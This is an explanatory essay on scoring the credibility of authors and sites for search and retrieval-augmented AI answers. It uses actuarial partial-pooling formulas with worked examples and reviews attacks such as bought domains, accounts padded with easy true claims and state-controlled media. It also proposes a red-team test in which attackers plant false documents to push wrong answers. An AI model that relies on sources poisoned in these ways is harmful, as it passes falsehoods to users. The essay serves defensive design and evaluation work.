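The easiest signals to fake are those a page supplies about itself, such as a professional design, an author's biography, a label in the source code or the word "verified". Publishing often is nearly as easy now that language models write the articles. A system that gives much weight to any of these will mostly favor people who have learned which signals it uses.

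Account or domain age, followers and incoming links used to be hard to fake because they took years to accumulate. An honest writer still needs years to acquire them, but an attacker can buy them, so they protect a system only when they cost more than a successful lie is worth. That may be enough protection for questions about dishwashers, but it is unlikely to be enough for questions about an election.

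The signals that are hardest to fake depend on people the attacker doesn't control. To fake an entry in a medical register, an attacker has to deceive or corrupt the people who run it. To fake corroboration from researchers who collected their own data, an attacker has to invent the researchers, their institutions and data that hold up when someone recalculates the results, and any of these can expose the fraud. A long record of being right on difficult questions is also hard to build, and an attacker who loses it by telling one lie can't easily rebuild it.

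Governments can mount attacks that nobody else can. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of the media, and found the same pattern in other countries with little press freedom. A state that controls most newspapers in a language can supply old domains, real journalists and apparent agreement at once. A developer can partly get around this by searching in several languages, since few governments control the press in more than one or two.

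## How can the levels be combined?

A score for a whole website draws on plenty of evidence but may not fit a particular author. The author's own record fits her but is usually short. Partial pooling combines the two and gives her record more weight as it grows. Insurers do much the same when they charge a new customer the average premium for similar people, then adjust it as her own history builds up.

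### The pooling formula

OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, gives the insurers' formula. Applied to authors, it becomes:

estimate = Z × author's record + (1 − Z) × site average

Z = author's checked claims ÷ (author's checked claims + k)

The author's record is her true claims divided by her checked claims. Putting that and Z into the first line gives:

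estimate = (k × site average + author's true claims) ÷ (k + author's checked claims)

In effect, the system gives every author k imaginary claims of average accuracy for the site, then adds her real ones.

To find k, the textbook divides the variation that chance causes in one author's results by the real variation between authors. For claims that are either true or false, this works out as:

k = site average × (1 − site average) ÷ variance of authors' accuracy − 1

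The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far authors typically are from the average. So k is larger when a site's authors are more alike.

Suppose an open platform's authors average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Then k = 0.24 ÷ 0.048 − 1 = 4. At an edited newspaper with an average of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.02, k is about 200.

| Author's true claims | Platform (average 0.60, k = 4) | Newspaper (average 0.90, k = 200) |
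|---|---|---|
| None checked | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 48 of 50 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

For example, the platform author with three true claims out of three gets (4 × 0.60 + 3) ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.77.

The platform's average counts for as much as four checked claims, so an author's own record outweighs it from the fifth claim onwards. The newspaper's average counts for as much as 200 checked claims. A site score is therefore useful for judging a newspaper's reporters but of little use for judging one member of a platform. If a reporter gets two of five checked claims wrong at a newspaper where hardly anyone is much below 0.90, the errors were probably bad luck.

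In the bottom row, the same record earns a higher estimate on the platform than at the newspaper because the formula assumes that all the newspaper's reporters, including her, are close to 0.90. It therefore treats most of her 96% as good luck. If she is exceptional, her estimate will be too low for a long time.

Estimating k requires checking several claims by each of many authors. If everyone on the platform were equally accurate, luck alone would give their scores on ten claims a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the observed standard deviation is 26 points, k is close to 4. At the newspaper, the two figures would be 9.5 and 9.7 points, too close to distinguish with a small sample. The resulting uncertainty about k has little effect, since using 50 instead of 200 would only lower the estimate for the reporter with three of five claims correct from 0.89 to 0.87.

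### When an average beats a record

Judging people by their colleagues can be more accurate than judging them by their own records, though it may seem unfair. A tutorial for the statistics program Stan uses the batting records of 18 baseball players from 1970. In their first 45 turns at bat, the best player got a hit 40% of the time and the worst 16%. If we predict each player's results for the rest of the season from those 45 turns, we miss by 5.9 percentage points on average. If we instead predict the group's average of 26.5% for everyone, we miss by only 3.1. Combining one-fifth of the player's own record with four-fifths of the group's average does slightly better, at 3.0. Professional players are fairly alike, though, so they resemble the newspaper's writers more than the platform's users.

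Researchers have had a similar argument about whether to judge a scientific paper by its journal. Many object to doing so because papers in the same journal receive very different numbers of citations. Waltman and Traag (2017), in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, reply that the papers might still be of similar value, because citations might be a poor measure of value. They imagine two journals with 100 papers each, where one has 80 valuable papers and the other has 20. If citations classify 90% of papers correctly, picking the highly cited papers finds 90 valuable ones, while picking every paper in the better journal finds 80. If citations classify only 70% correctly, picking the highly cited papers finds 70 valuable ones, so the journal is the better guide.

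In that second case, a rarely cited paper in the better journal is still more likely to be valuable (63%) than a highly cited one in the other journal (37%). Waltman and Traag don't claim to know which case is closer to reality, and expect it to vary by field and journal. In a retrieval system, fact-checks of an author's claims are the equivalent of citations. If a program does the checking and is often wrong, the developer should give each check less weight and rely more on the site average.

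### Three easy claims

With this formula, a few true posts can raise a new account's estimate a lot on a varied platform, and an attacker can exploit that. Someone who opens a fake account and posts three easy facts, such as the capitals of three countries, raises the account's estimate from 0.60 to 0.77.

A developer could slow this down by raising k to 20, which would give the fake account a score of only 0.65. But the score of the honest author with 48 true claims out of 50 would fall from 0.93 to 0.86. A newcomer who is right 95% of the time would need about 120 checked claims to reach 0.90, compared with 24 when k is 4. At two checkable claims a month, reaching 0.90 would take five years instead of one.

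Setting k at 20 also implies that the platform's authors differ by only about 11 points, which is false in this example. The developer would be deliberately using a wrong number as a defence. Some theory supports this. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) proved for a simple model of online dealings that, when people can freely replace their identities, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers earn trust.

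It is probably better to leave k unchanged and count easy claims for less. If each easy claim counts as a fifth of a claim, the fake account gets (2.4 + 0.6) ÷ (4 + 0.6) = 0.65, the same as with k at 20. An author who makes difficult claims keeps her 0.93. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) suggests something similar for online marketplaces, where ratings from expensive sales would count for more than ratings from cheap ones. It describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned through honest sales and by praising each other.

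Someone still has to decide which claims are easy. One rough test is whether many independent sites already state the same fact. If they do, the claim shows little about its author, who could have copied it.

### Different subjects

An author's accuracy on one subject is weak evidence of her accuracy on another. Li and colleagues describe truth-discovery methods that give one source separate reliability scores for different topics or kinds of fact. Dividing the scores this way soon leaves too little data for each, so it helps to give a little weight to the source's claims on other subjects.

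Take the epidemiologist with six true claims out of six on vaccines and three out of four on the economy. If she writes on the platform and each claim on another subject counts as a quarter of a claim, her estimates are:

| Subject of the new claim | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | (2.4 + 6 + 0.75) ÷ (4 + 6 + 1) | 0.83 |
| The economy | (2.4 + 3 + 1.5) ÷ (4 + 4 + 1.5) | 0.73 |
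| Something new to her | (2.4 + 2.25) ÷ (4 + 2.5) | 0.72 |

Counting claims on other subjects at a fixed fraction fails when the record is long. An account with 48 true claims out of 50 about cycling would get an estimate of 0.87 for its first claim about a food supplement, which would reward people for buying old accounts. Capping the total weight of claims on other subjects at four claims fixes this by lowering the estimate to 0.78.

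### Old claims

The basic formula also gives a claim from ten years ago the same weight as one from last week. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that reputation systems of this type assume behaviour never changes. But authors change because they move to new subjects, lose a good editor or sell the account.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to multiply the old totals by a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 each time new evidence arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the record never counts for more than ten claims, however long it is. Suppose an author who has been right 96% of the time makes five false claims in a row. With forgetting, her estimate on the platform drops from 0.86 to 0.58. Without it, her estimate would drop only from 0.93 to 0.85, and a system might go on trusting her for months.

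Forgetting also limits honest authors' scores. With the same factor, even someone who is never wrong can't score above 0.89 on this platform. A factor of 0.98 keeps the equivalent of 50 claims and raises that limit to 0.97, but the score reacts more slowly to changes. It would make sense to forget faster after a visible break, such as a new owner or a sudden change of subject.

### When the author is unknown

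Many pages have no byline, or one that the system can't match to a record. The system then has to fall back on a larger group. In Google's Knowledge-Based Trust project, Dong and colleagues did this for websites, starting with the facts about one property on one page. If there were too few to judge, they combined all the site's facts about that property, and if there were still too few, all the facts on the site.

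A switch like this causes sudden jumps if a developer applies it to authors. With a minimum of five claims, a platform author whose four claims are all true would get the site average of 0.60, and a fifth true claim would raise her score to 1.00. With partial pooling, the fifth claim would raise it only from 0.80 to 0.82. The order of groups is still useful for choosing which average to pool towards. A system might use the average for signed health writers on the same platform if it has enough of them, then fall back to everyone on the platform, and then to similar sites.

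For a self-hosted newsletter, the group is similar newsletters, whose accuracy averaged 0.71 in the earlier example. The variation in their accuracy gives a k of about 3.6, so the epidemiologist's newsletter would start at 0.71 and rise to 0.85 once nine of ten claims had proved true.

The system can also combine estimates when an author match is uncertain. If there is a 70% probability that the author is the Maria Garcia with an estimate of 0.93, and the system would otherwise treat her as a newcomer at 0.60, it can use 0.7 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.83. When a known author moves from a newspaper to a platform, her newspaper claims should count for less than her posts, because an editor checked them. If 19 of 20 were true and each counts as half a claim, she starts on the platform at 0.85, well above a newcomer's 0.60 but somewhat below her newspaper record.

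### Checking the claim when the stakes are high

The estimate of an author's reliability can serve as the starting probability that her claim is true. Suppose an independent source that is right 90% of the time confirms a yes-or-no claim by a newcomer. The odds that she is right rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, which raises the probability from 60% to 93%. This one check raises it as much as 50 checked claims did for the other author. If the source contradicts her instead, the probability falls to 14%.

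So when a claim matters, a check of the claim is usually worth more than a better estimate of the author. A developer can't afford one for every sentence, but can use a simple rule:

check the claim if (1 − estimate) × cost of being wrong > cost of checking

If a check costs 2 cents and a wrong film release date costs the user the equivalent of 10 cents, an author rated 0.93 isn't worth checking, because the expected loss is only 0.7 cents. If a wrong drug dose could cost thousands of dollars, the system should check even an author rated 0.99. The rule assumes that a check catches the error, but it may not if nobody else has covered the subject.

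### Exclude, rerank or inform

Once the system has a credibility estimate, it can exclude doubtful pages, rank them lower, or describe their sources to the model and the reader. The choice among these can matter more than the precision of the estimate.

A minimum of 0.70 would exclude every newcomer on the platform, including the experts, and then admit the fake account after three easy claims. Any fixed threshold gives an attacker a precise target. Exclusion suits sources with evidence of fraud, such as a site that has already impersonated a newspaper, more than sources the system knows little about.

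Reranking is more gradual. If a system multiplies similarity by the estimate, a newcomer's page with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.48. It still outranks a page by the author whose estimate is 0.93 if the author's page has a similarity below about 0.51. A newcomer's page that answers the question directly can therefore outrank a trusted author's page that barely mentions it. But reranking can still push out the page that settles the question, as Ge and colleagues found with site ratings.

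A description can also show how much evidence an estimate is based on. An author with 77 true claims out of 100 gets 0.76 on the platform, and the newcomer with three out of three gets 0.77, but the first estimate is typically off by about 4 points and the second by about 15. "New account, three checked claims, all about capital cities" would give a reader much more information than "0.77", and it would make the trick with easy claims obvious.

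Labels can describe an article as well as its source. According to Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, a "Highly Cited" badge marks articles that many other stories have cited, to help people find the original reporting. This could help a journalist who broke a story on an obscure site. But the badge is based on citations, and journalists also cite articles that turn out to be wrong.

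These uses work best together. A system could exclude known frauds, rank weak sources slightly lower, and give the model a short description of every remaining source. A mistaken credibility estimate would then seldom remove a good page altogether.

### Letting users set the weights

Some search engines already let users adjust the ranking. Kagi's *Website Info & Personalized Results* describes five settings for each website: block, lower, normal, higher, and pin to the top. A user can also turn off all of these settings for a single search, which is an easy way to see which results they have been missing.

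Google has moved in the same direction. Southern (2026), in *Google Merges Preferred Sources & Discover Follows Into Favorites*, reports that on December 1 Google was combining two such features into one. More important than the new name is that a user's choice of sources now affects which links appear in Google's AI answers. In May 2026, Google described labelling links from chosen sources in those answers. Its current documentation for website owners explains that a favourite site is now also more likely to appear as a supporting link.

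In the older version for news results, users could still see other sites. Over half of the early testers who chose sources picked four or more. By May, people had chosen more than 345,000 different sources, so they don't all pick the same few newspapers.

But Google accepts domains and subdomains as favourites and rejects sections of a site, such as example.com/blog. A reader could therefore choose a writer at name.substack.com but not one at medium.com/@name. Someone who trusts only a newspaper's health correspondent has to favour the whole paper.

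A user's choice of sources is also weak evidence of accuracy. *Preferred Sources & AI Mode Are Creating Filter Bubbles* (Southern, 2026) criticises such tools for rewarding publishers that readers already trust, while others first have to get noticed. A system could use a user's favourites to choose between equally good links, but not to estimate whether a claim is true. This limits the damage from a bad choice. It is also hard to exploit, because a fake supporter's favourites change only that supporter's results. That protection would disappear if a company combined everyone's choices into one rating for all users.

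### A fair test of the schemes

Invented numbers can't show whether pooling would improve real answers, and existing tests don't settle it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried source weights on only ten questions and didn't test for statistical significance. They recommend a harder test in which attackers fake the labels of trusted sources.

*ReliableRAG* (2026) has a tougher design in one respect, because the researchers planted three false documents for each question, all supporting the same wrong answer. They also ran the system twice, once with ideal credibility scores (10 for every genuine document and 1 for every false one) and once with scores estimated by a model. The difference in accuracy between the two runs shows how much the system loses because its scores are wrong, rather than because it uses good scores badly. But the high-credibility documents all came from Wikipedia,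 so the test can't show what happens when a respected source makes a mistake.

A fair comparison would need at least four kinds of question:

- ordinary questions, where the reputable site is right;
- questions that an expert's post on a platform answers correctly and better-known sites get wrong or don't cover;
- questions on which a prestigious outlet published an error that it or someone else later corrected;
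- questions that attackers have targeted, with full knowledge of the rule.

The correct answers would have to come from official records, recalculated data or later events, not from the reputation of any source in the test. Each author's record should include only claims checked before the question's date, because a later correction would reveal the answer. Developers should set k and the other numbers using one group of authors and sites, then run the test on another.

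Every scheme should start from the same retrieved pages, use the same model and have the same limit on extra searches. Otherwise claim checking might score higher only because it used more pages. The researchers would also need to check whether the model used the pages at all. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) reports that models sometimes answer without using the retrieved documents, so its system scores a source's usefulness separately from its reliability. The researchers could first ask every question without any documents and drop those that the model already gets right.

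The attackers should get a fixed budget, say $1,000, and build a separate attack on each scheme, because an attack designed for site ratings would make author ratings look safer than they are, and vice versa. The test should count how many false answers the attackers can produce within that budget. They would probably buy old domains to raise their site scores and post true claims that are easy to get right to raise their author scores.

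Researchers should report the results for each kind of question separately, because the overall average depends on how many of each kind the test includes. Suppose site ratings get 95% of ordinary questions right, 20% of those that need an expert's post and 10% of those where a prestigious source is wrong, while pooling gets 93%, 70% and 30%. If each of the two harder kinds makes up 5% of the test, pooling scores 88.7% overall and site ratings score 87.0%. If each makes up 1%, site ratings score higher, with 93.4% to pooling's 92.1%. A developer therefore also needs a separate sample of real searches to find out how common each kind is.

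The harder groups must also be large enough to reveal differences between schemes. Distinguishing a scheme that gets 60% right from one that gets 70% right takes about 350 questions for each scheme, or usually fewer if both answer the same ones. Finding 350 expert posts that were right when the better-known sites were wrong would be slow, which may be the main reason nobody has run such a test.
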